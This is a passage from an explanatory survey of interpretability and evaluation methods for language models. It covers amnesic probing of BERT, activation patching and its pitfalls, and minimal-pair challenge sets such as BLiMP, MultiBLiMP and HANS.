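The old probe scores both nouns at 0, but a new one with w = (1, −1) still separates them perfectly. The method therefore trains another probe, projects away its direction and repeats. Elazar and colleagues stopped when a new probe scored within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. In the example, the second round reduces both nouns to (0, 0), which also removes all the other information in the layer.

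BERT has 768 dimensions, so it can lose a few and keep most of its information, but any removal might do some harm. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They did all this at BERT's last layer, just before it predicts a word. With nothing removed, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common label | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after random removal |
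|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

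The results for parts of speech are convincing, because removing part-of-speech information damaged BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did. The first row is much weaker evidence, because with 738 of 768 dimensions gone, BERT could predict hardly anything, whichever directions the researchers removed. A probe for phrase boundaries scored about 25 points higher than always guessing the most common label, yet removing phrase-boundary information slightly improved BERT's predictions.

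Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it (p = 0.87). However, they tested only six properties, which is too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The number of directions removed also ranged from 22 to 738, and they accept that this makes it hard to say which property matters most. The phrase-boundary result better supports their main point that BERT need not use what a probe can decode, because one clear case is enough to show this.

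Even that result depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting. The table is for words that BERT could see in its input, but BERT learned by predicting hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word, BERT predicted about 57% correctly before any information was removed. Removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to work out a word from context.

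Removing part-of-speech information from BERT harmed its predictions of some kinds of words much more than others. Its accuracy on hidden conjunctions fell from 78% to 4% and on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT often replaced grammatical words with words that have a meaning of their own. For example, it predicted "rotate" instead of "and", "say" instead of "of", and "final" instead of "a". Without the information that a hidden word is a conjunction, BERT has thousands of other words to choose from.

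### Why the two papers disagree

Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can pick out features a model uses. Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the property. These conclusions are compatible, although Belinkov presents them as contrary. Giulianelli and colleagues studied one property, chosen because the task requires it, and measured the effect on sentences designed to test agreement. This can show that some probes find information a model uses. Elazar and colleagues tested several properties and measured the effect on words in general, which can show that other probes don't. In their own results, the probe for parts of speech did find information that matters.

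Researchers still disagree about how well probe scores predict whether a model uses a property. In a 2021 study cited by Belinkov, Lovering and colleagues used description length, the measure Voita and Titov had introduced, to assess how easily a probe could extract a property. They found that models were more likely to behave consistently with properties that were easier to extract, which contrasts with the results of amnesic probing. Accuracy may be a poor predictor of use because it doesn't show how much training the probe needed.

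A property may also be easiest to decode in one layer but matter more in another. BERT's predictions of masked words worsened most when Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information around layer 3 or at layer 12. A probe could decode parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers, so its scores would not have shown that layer 3 mattered.

### Does the edit remove the right thing?

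An intervention is stronger evidence than a probe score only if it changes what the researchers think it changes. Projection removes only what a linear probe can find, so non-linear later layers may recover the property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The model may therefore have used a property even if an edit like this has no effect on the output.

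Projection can also remove too much. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved in 2022 that a probe is likely to rely partly on features that merely correlate with the property, even when the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. For example, if plural subjects are more common in the longer training sentences, the probe's weights will partly reflect sentence length. Projecting out those weights then deletes some information about length and may leave some about number. If the model's predictions get worse, the lost information about length may be the reason. Elazar and colleagues had given a similar warning about their own method.

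Repeated projections increase the damage. *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes that each one shortens the representation, and that enough of them reduce it to zero, as two did in the example above. One remedy is to choose a better direction. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) projects away the direction between the averages of the two groups. In the example that direction is (5, 1), and one projection moves both nouns to the same point, about (−0.08, 0.38), so no probe can tell them apart. One dimension remains. In tests on gender in word vectors, this single projection worked about as well as 35 rounds of the repeated method and changed the similarities between other words less.

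Elazar and colleagues had also checked whether the projection removed more than the intended property. They attached the correct label to each altered representation as an extra vector and retrained only the word-prediction step. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing labels could account for the damage. With grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the projection had removed other information too. Retraining with the extra labels adds three or four percentage points even when nothing has been removed, so a score can exceed the original 94%.

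Other objections apply to edits that replace information instead of deleting it. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy part of its activations from one run into the other. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned that copying a single direction can create an effect that ordinary processing never produces. Suppose that one unit is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer reads it. A second unit would affect the verb, but it is always 0 on ordinary text. Now copy the direction (1, 1)/√2 from a plural sentence into a singular one:

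(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second unit is now active, and the verb changes. A researcher might conclude that the model stores grammatical number along this direction, although on ordinary text the information affects the verb in some other way. One way to detect the problem is to copy each unit alone, which would have no effect.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because some good explanations also fit it. They attributed the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their method. The warning still matters for searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output, because they can find illusory directions.

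In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more general problem. Researchers sometimes test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm by training a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then take two inputs and swap the part of their activations that stands for one variable. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, it can match any network to any algorithm. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always give different activations and that the network solves the task.

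One practical test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

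These scores came from held-out examples, so the map had not just memorised its training set, although all the sentences were of the same general kind. Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. The simplest defence is to allow only linear maps, but this fails if the model stores the variable along a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does with line length. As in the earlier dispute about whether probes should be simple or powerful, it helps to compare the result with a random network and to report how complex the map had to be. In the largest model for which Sutter and colleagues trained maps, the maps could be simpler as the model's training went on.

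### What each kind of evidence allows

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many disputes about interpretability come from claims that are stronger than the evidence for them. They sort claims into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and use a model's refusal to answer harmful requests as an example:

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
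|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go with refusal? | A probe can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the edit works on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this particular prompt? | The change would have worked on this run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

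A probe supports only claims about association. Even if it predicts refusal perfectly, an earlier layer may have detected something else, such as an aggressive tone, that affects both the activations and the refusal. Editing the activations the probe reads would then have no effect on the refusal. An ablation supports a claim about intervention, but only for the edit and prompts tested. Other parts of the model may also produce refusals, so an ablation doesn't show that the edited part is the only one that does.

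Counterfactual questions are easier to answer for a language model than for a patient in a medical trial, who cannot both take a drug and not take it. Researchers can run the same prompt again with an edit and compare the results. Predicting the results of untried edits and prompts is harder. Joshi and colleagues say this requires a model of how the network's parts affect one another, which few studies provide. They also class automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features as evidence of association only.

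### Decodability and effect in newer models

Several studies from 2026 measured both how well a probe finds information and how much the same model uses it. The largest gap between the two is in *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), which follows six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters through training. Xun tested eight saved versions of each model, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, on four kinds of short-answer task. For each version, Xun trained a linear probe to predict a target variable from the activations, then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured how far this moved the model towards the right answer. Xun compared this effect with that of random directions of the same length.

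The probes were already almost perfect at step 1,000, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. The models' own answers took much longer to improve. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.52, close to guessing, to 0.91 at the end of training. Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It made the answers worse in four combinations, all within the first 2,000 steps. It improved them only in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and that effect had vanished by step 16,000.

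About two of 48 results should pass Xun's threshold by chance, so the five exceptions need little explanation. The 43 null results matter more, but the test could have missed small effects in the two largest models, where its noise was about 0.03. The largest effect in any model was 0.016 on the answer score. A probe that scores 0.99 after 1,000 steps may also be detecting something obvious in the prompt's wording, and a baseline using only the words would help to settle this. Xun found no effect at any strength of push, but changed only one layer at a time, and always along the direction the probe had learned. A repetition on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

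Despite the title of their paper, *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that removing a probe's direction changed some of a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give false answers to factual true-or-false statements, and used a published probe that separates true statements from false ones. Removing the probe's direction from layer 20 changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements.

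The gap appeared when they broke the direction down into the features of a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 items. They ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer is to each. The top 100 of the two lists had only 12 features in common, although chance would give fewer than one. They then removed groups of 16 features:

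| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Chosen by their contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest sensitivity of the answer | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The features in the first row did best because the researchers selected them partly by how strongly each one is active. A feature can align closely with the probe and still be inactive on nearly every statement, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. The probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to which features matter, but a score that combined the weights with the activations was a good one.

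In every group the model continued to answer "True" or "False", so the edits had not simply broken it. However, they did not make its answers truthful. In one test on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The edit made the model more likely to answer "False" whether or not the statement was true. The advantage over features that only the probe ranked highly was also smaller on new data, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

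Features can affect the output without being necessary for it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. A sparse autoencoder produced features that were strongly selective for particular names. Removing one lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, in the direction its selectivity would predict, but the average preference was 3.73, so the answer seldom changed. Even with fifteen such features removed, the model was right on 98% of prompts. The fifteen explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the same information could also be elsewhere, as with the sentiment neuron. More selective features also tended to have weaker effects (r = −0.56), so choosing features for their selectivity would have favoured those with less influence on the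 output.

Some information can be decoded but cannot be removed without side effects. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both text and images. They removed the direction between the average text and image representations while the model solved problems stated only in words. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy on a navigation task fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a similar model trained only on text, lowered navigation accuracy by 2 points.

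Two of the other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, process images one way to understand them and another way to generate them. Removing a single direction linked to generation mainly harmed spatial reasoning. Probes could also decode spatial information from the representations linked to understanding, but this information overlapped with much of what the models need for other tasks. Removing it harmed performance in general, so the ablation could not show whether the models used it for spatial reasoning.

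## How is a challenge set built and scored?

Researchers choose each sentence in a challenge set for what it tests, whereas most other test data are samples of ordinary text. Unlike probes and interventions, a challenge set needs only a model's output, such as a probability, a label or a translation, so researchers can use the same set on systems that work in different ways.

A system's average score on a sample of sentences can hide almost everything about how it handles rare constructions. Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence was singular or plural, and it was wrong only 0.83% of the time. Another LSTM, which received only the common nouns before the verb, was still wrong only 4.2% of the time, because most sentences are easy. But when the last noun before the verb was an attractor (a noun that differs in number from the subject),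 the first network was wrong about 6% of the time and the second 46%.

In 1996, Lehmann and colleagues contrasted test suites with samples of this kind. According to Belinkov and Glass, Lehmann's group named four key properties of a test suite: systematicity, control over the data, negative examples and exhaustivity. For number agreement, a systematic suite would include singular and plural subjects, each with and without an attractor. Control means the author decides which words appear, so two sentences differ only in the intended way. Negative examples are sentences that break the rule, such as "The keys is on the table", which edited text seldom contains. An exhaustive suite would cover every construction that can separate a subject from its verb.

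Researchers were using test suites for machine translation by 1990, but the approach then went out of fashion for about two decades. Belinkov and Glass speculate that large-scale quantitative evaluation of statistical systems displaced it. Most challenge sets for neural networks cover a few phenomena and are not meant to be exhaustive. They differ in how much control researchers gave up to keep the sentences natural.

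### Hard cases from real text

Linzen and colleagues could use almost any Wikipedia sentence with a present-tense verb, because the verb's form gives the right answer and its other form gives a wrong one. This produced about 1.35 million examples without hand labelling. They used 9% for training, 1% for tuning and 90% for testing. The test share was far larger than usual because they needed enough sentences of the rarest kinds. They then used an automatic parser to find the subjects and sorted the sentences by number of attractors.

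The network trained for this task was wrong on 4.1% of sentences with exactly one attractor and 17.6% of those with four. With four attractors, the networks that received only nouns were wrong up to 84% of the time, far more often than if they had guessed. The full network also made more errors when no word marked the start of a relative clause. It was wrong on 25% of sentences like "The landmarks this article lists here are", compared with 9.9% when a word such as "that" introduced the clause.

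Linzen and colleagues also trained a network of the same size only to predict the next word, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two verb forms. It was wrong on 6.78% of sentences overall and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. A much larger language model from Google, with 1.04 billion parameters, was wrong on 28.5% of sentences with one attractor, compared with 32.6% for the small one. They concluded that networks do not learn agreement well enough by learning to predict words.

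Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues overturned that conclusion less than two years later, in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They tested their own LSTM language model on the same set, and it did far better than Google's and came close to the network trained specifically on agreement. They credited careful tuning but did not establish which differences mattered most. Their result did show that the earlier failures did not come from word prediction as such.

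### Grammatical nonsense

Another weakness of sentences from real text is that their meaning can reveal the answer. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could choose the plural verb because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava and colleagues therefore rewrote real sentences as nonsense with the same grammar.

"Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically" (Gulordava et al., 2018) built its challenge set from treebanks, which are collections of text annotated with parse trees, in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. A program searched for constructions in which two words always agree in number and at least three other words come between them. It then replaced every noun, verb, adjective and other content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form, leaving words like "the" and "for" alone. For example, "It presents the case for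 marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model passes if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find" after the preceding words.

Each original sentence has nine nonsense versions. The table gives the share of correct choices for an LSTM and two simpler models that could use only a window of five words:

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
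|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of original sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| LSTM, nonsense | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
| Five-word LSTM, nonsense | 78.0% | 58.2% | 77.5% | 85.7% |
| Five-word n-gram model, nonsense | 52.8% | 43.4% | 61.7% | 56.8% |

The LSTM lost between 7 and 14 percentage points when the sentences stopped making sense. People have similar difficulty. Italian speakers who chose between the two forms were right 94.5% of the time on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense, a drop of 6 points compared with the LSTM's 7. Without the human scores, the LSTM's drop could be mistaken for proof that it had relied on meaning for some of its success.

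The English figures come from only two constructions and 41 sentences, which Giulianelli and colleagues also used for their intervention. Some of the sentences were ambiguous. After "if you have any questions or", the intended word is the verb "need", but "needs" also fits because it can be a noun. In this construction the LSTM did better on the nonsense sentences (82.5%) than on the originals (67.5%), probably because the replacement words were less ambiguous.

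### Two ways to test a translation system

A neural translation system assigns a probability to any translation of a sentence, including one it did not generate. Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, used this to test systems that translate English into German. He took 22,191 sentences with human translations and wrote rules that introduce a single error into the German. For "that the plan will be approved", the correct translation ends in the singular "wird", and the altered one ends in the plural "werden". Other rules change the gender of an article, add or remove a negation, or swap two letters in a name. The rules produced about 97,000 contrastive pairs, each with a correct translation and an altered one.

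Sennrich wanted to know whether systems that write German one character at a time are as grammatical as those that write it in larger pieces of words. The standard automatic measure, BLEU, counts short sequences of words that a translation shares with a human one, and it hardly separated the systems. The contrastive pairs did:

| System | BLEU | Names | Agreement, subject next to verb | Agreement, more than 15 words apart |
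|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces in and out | 26.7 | 96.1% | 95.2% | 90.7% |
| Word pieces in, characters out | 26.0 | 98.6% | 94.0% | 85.2% |
| Characters in and out | 26.2 | 98.3% | 94.5% | 82.3% |

Systems that wrote one character at a time handled unfamiliar names better than systems that wrote in word pieces, but they were worse at agreement between distant words. One likely reason is that a sentence has many more characters than word pieces, so the systems have to carry information over more steps.

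The pairs show which of two given translations the system assigns a higher probability, but the system might produce neither. For a sentence about Robert Lewandowski's chances in a football match, one system gave the plural verb "hatten" a higher probability than the correct "hatte". The human translator had put the chances first and the subject last, a less common order in German. When the system produced its own translation, it put Lewandowski first and made no mistake. A system can also assign the correct version in a pair a higher probability and still make the same error in its own translation.

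People can score a challenge set by reading the system's translations. Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, wrote 108 short English sentences that cannot be translated correctly into French word for word. For example, "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", with the names swapped. With two exceptions, they used words that occurred at least 100 times in their training text, so that rare words alone would not explain a failure. Three bilingual judges answered one yes-or-no question about each translation, such as whether the verb agreed with its subject, and ignored any other mistakes. All three agreed on 89% of the translations.

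| System | BLEU | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 34.2 | 31% |
| The same, with more French text | 36.5 | 32% |
| Neural system | 36.9 | 53% |
| Google Translate, December 2016 | – | 68% |

The extra French text raised BLEU by 2.3 points but barely helped with the challenge set sentences. Switching to a neural system raised BLEU by only 0.4 points, but it raised the challenge set score by 21 percentage points.

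All four systems failed on every sentence of the "misses" type, and on "Terry swam across the river", where French needs the equivalent of "crossed the river by swimming". Only Google's system could translate sentences like "The girl whom he was dancing with is rich", getting all six right. Most types have only three to six sentences, so a single translation can change a type's score by up to 33 percentage points. Sennrich's set has 35,105 pairs for subject–verb agreement alone. Belinkov and Glass found the same trade-off in other challenge sets, with handwritten ones covering more kinds of phenomena and automatically generated ones containing far more examples.

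### Sentences from templates

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, combined wide coverage with large numbers by using templates. In simplified form, one template is

[name] had [verb that takes an object] that [singular noun / plural noun]

A program fills the slots from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, each with notes on its grammar and meaning, such as whether a verb takes an object. It produces pairs like "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one. The benchmark has 67 types of pair, grouped into twelve categories, with 1,000 examples of each type. Researchers also used templates for HANS, a test of natural language inference.

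Twenty people checked five pairs of each type by choosing the better sentence. Their majority choice matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and Warstadt and colleagues dropped two further types that failed this check. Individual people matched it only 88.6% of the time, which is the fairer comparison for a single model:

| Category | 5-gram model | LSTM | GPT-2 | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
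| All twelve | 61.2% | 69.8% | 81.5% | 88.6% |
| Reflexives ("Many girls insulted themselves/herself") | 47.9% | 91.7% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 60.3% | 80.1% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Words like "ever" that usually need a negative | 45.5% | 51.7% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
| Islands ("Which bikes is John fixing?" / "Which is John fixing bikes?") | 57.2% | 46.6% | 70.6% | 84.9% |

Islands are parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move to the front. Scores on islands and reflexives differ greatly, but an overall score hides this difference. Attractors also lowered accuracy on agreement by 22 points for GPT-2 and 20 for the LSTM.

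Testing a rule with several types of sentence also guards against overestimating what a model has learned. Models mostly recognised the error in sentences like "Brett knew what many waiters find hats", where "hats" fills the gap that should be left for "what". But they failed on sentences like "Brett knew that many waiters find", where the object is missing. If only the first type had been tested, it would have looked as though the models had learned how "what" relates to the gap later in the sentence.

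Templates give control, but they also produce some odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does little harm because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety. Unfamiliar vocabulary seems to be a minor problem for more recent models. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) rebuilt the pairs with rare and very rare words, which made the sentences less probable but lowered overall accuracy only modestly. Accuracy fell most on contrasts that depend on knowing how a particular word behaves, and less on contrasts with visible grammatical endings.

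### From probabilities to a score

To score a pair, researchers multiply together the probability of each word given the words before it. Take "The keys to the cabinet are here." and the same sentence with "is". The first five words are identical, so they have the same probability in both, which we can call p. Suppose the model gives these probabilities to the verb, "here" and the full stop:

P(… are here.) = p × 0.20 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.0024p

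P(… is here.) = p × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.0008p

The acceptable sentence is more probable, so the model passes this pair. Its accuracy on a set is the share of pairs it passes. Many researchers also report the difference between the two log probabilities, here ln 3, or about 1.1, because it shows how much more probable the acceptable sentence is.

Linzen and colleagues compared only the verbs, which gives the same result here because 0.20 is more than 0.10. But if the model had given "is" a probability of 0.25, it would fail at the verb and still pass on the whole sentence, since 0.25 × 0.02 × 0.40 gives only 0.0020p. The word "here" is more probable after "are", which outweighs the wrong preference at the verb. Warstadt and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs that allow both and found broadly similar results. The results differed for some models and phenomena, and one transformer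 did much worse on agreement when they scored whole sentences.

Length can also distort the score. Each extra token multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below 1, so longer sentences tend to be less probable. Even sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens if the model splits one of the verbs into pieces. One remedy is to average the log-probability over the tokens, as *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) does for BLiMP. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) warns that adjustments for length and word frequency can change the results, so scores are comparable only when researchers calculate them in the same way.

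The method needs pairs because a grammatical sentence can have a low probability. In Gulordava and colleagues' nonsense sentences, neither form of the target word was ever the model's most probable next word. For example, almost any common word is more likely than the correct form, "finds", after "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and".

### Asking the model instead

Researchers can also ask a chatbot which sentence is better instead of comparing the sentences' probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether the two approaches give the same answer. In their direct method, they compare probabilities as above. In the prompting method, they present "The keys to the cabinet" as the start of a sentence, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are"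 as answers. To answer correctly, a model has to apply the rule and also interpret a question about language.

Hu and Levy tried three kinds of prompt on three Flan-T5 models from Google and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The grammar tests used 390 sentence pairs from BLiMP and 345 from SyntaxGym. The direct method nearly always did best. Prompts that showed both sentences worked better than prompts about one sentence at a time, at least for models that did better than chance. The further a prompt was from plain word prediction, the less its results resembled those of the direct method. Other researchers had used wrong answers to such prompts as evidence that language models lack basic knowledge of language, but Hu and Levy argue that this evidence is inconclusive.

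*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared direct probabilities with prompting on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using 1,048 pairs and eight prompts. Models below 70 billion parameters did better with direct probabilities, while those with 70 billion or more did better with prompting. Even when both methods gave high accuracy, they often failed on different pairs. Agreement between them was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

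Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers reveal its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should match that model's probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. The answers did not match better, so although they may be a good guide to English grammar, they give no special access to how the model would predict words.

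The two methods also give different results on tests of meaning. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) covers scalar inferences, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". Prompting gave higher scores than direct probabilities for nearly all models, and the correlation between the methods was sometimes close to zero or negative. However, accuracy was the share of "true" responses, so a model that tended to answer "true" would score well whatever it had learned.

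Measuring probabilities directly is therefore the safer way to find out what a model has learned about grammar from its training text. Prompts are the right test of whether a chatbot can judge grammar for a user, and they are often the only option for commercial models. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped providing the necessary probabilities for one of its models.

### Beyond English

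Belinkov and Glass complained in 2018 that nearly all challenge sets outside translation were in English, and named Gulordava and colleagues' set as a notable exception. Researchers have since built minimal-pair sets for Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish, Irish and Italian, among others. *BLiMP-RO* added Romanian in November 2026. It has about ten handwritten pairs per construction, and 50 to 56 native speakers judged each item. *TatBLiMP* (2026) covers Tatar, with some sentences adapted from Turkish.

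Human checking is slow, but using a language model in place of the speakers makes the benchmark easier for language models, according to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), which uses English, Dutch and Quebec French sets. One plausible reason is that the model would discard pairs that other models would also get wrong.

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) built the set with the widest coverage, *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, which has 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. To cover so many languages, they gave up variety and tested only whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects in number, person or gender. Their program takes sentences from existing treebanks and uses tables of word forms to replace the correct form with a wrong one.

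The "wrong" form may be acceptable in some languages, so the program first estimates from the treebanks how often a verb has the same feature as its subject. When a plural subject comes before the verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% in Turkish, where a singular verb is also correct. Jumelet and colleagues kept a type of agreement if the data showed that the verb matched its subject more than 90% of the time, or if there were too few sentences to tell. In 14 of the 101 languages, all the pairs come from types with too few sentences. People made only spot checks of the results.

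The program also keeps at most 100 pairs for each type of agreement, favouring sentences with rare combinations of properties such as distance and attractors. This reduced the set from 1.4 million pairs and made it less like an average sample.

The table groups the languages by how common they are on the web:

| Model | English | Most common 10% of languages | Middle 30% | Least common 60% | All 101 |
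|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 99.0% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 81.1% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.6% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 78.3% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, chat version | 98.3% | 94.8% | 89.9% | 74.1% | 85.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 99.5% | 92.5% | 84.6% | 74.4% | 82.7% |

The model with the best English score has the worst overall score, so English results are a poor guide to other languages. Model size is not the main obstacle to a high score. The Goldfish models have about 125 million parameters, and each learned a single language from at most a gigabyte of text, yet they averaged 93.8% on the 70 languages they cover. Gemma scored 93.2% on the same languages and Llama 92.6%. Jumelet and colleagues could not tell whether the large models' scores were lowered by too little text in the rarer languages, poor-quality text, or having to handle many languages at once. Chatbot training also tended to lower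 scores, and Gemma's fell from 90.2% to 85.8%.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and in October 2026 *BLiMPPI* still used six of the models from Jumelet and colleagues' study. It tests models on polarity items, words like "ever" that can appear only in certain contexts. In Greek, the six models averaged 87.5% on polarity items and 98.6% on agreement. In Icelandic, they averaged 66.7% and 86.4%, but results differed enormously between models. Gemma 3 27B chose correctly in 44 of the 47 Icelandic pairs, and EuroLLM 9B, a model designed for European languages, in only 3.

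## What does passing or failing a challenge set show?

EuroLLM 9B did far worse on the Icelandic pairs than it would have by guessing, so it must have preferred the wrong sentences for some consistent reason, but that reason can't be determined from the score. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) instead began by working out which faulty rules a model might have learned, then wrote sentences on which those rules give the wrong answer. They called the resulting challenge set HANS.

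HANS tests natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me", while "I live in Carrollton" leaves open whether the speaker owns a house there. Models usually learn the task from MultiNLI, the dataset Ravichander and colleagues took their past-tense sentences from.

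### Three shortcuts

When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the premise usually entails it. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 such pairs in MultiNLI's training data that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. A model could therefore do well by looking for shared words and ignoring how they fit together. HANS tests three versions of this shortcut, each a special case of the one above it:

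| Shortcut | The model assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete unit of its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

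Even the 261 contradicting pairs may do little to stop a model from learning the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a separate rule for negation and still use the shortcut for everything else.

HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 examples each. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so there are no absurd hypotheses, like "The book read the student", that a model could reject for their absurdity alone. They counted "contradiction" and "neutral" together as "not entailed", so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

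BERT, trained on MultiNLI, scored 84% on that dataset's ordinary test. On HANS, it was right 95% to 99% of the time where the shortcuts work. Where they fail, it was right on 16% of lexical overlap examples, 4% of subsequence examples and 16% of constituent examples. It got all of the simplest cases wrong, where the subject and object swap places ("The doctors visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctors").

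The split between BERT's scores on the two halves of HANS shows that it was following something close to the shortcuts, not guessing as its overall average of about 55% might suggest. Human scores help to confirm this, because online workers did about equally well when the right answer was "entailed" (75%) and when it was "not entailed" (77%). Some of the sentences are hard, since the workers averaged only 76% overall, even after McCoy and colleagues had excluded the 105 out of 200 who failed simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%.

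### A missing ability or missing examples?

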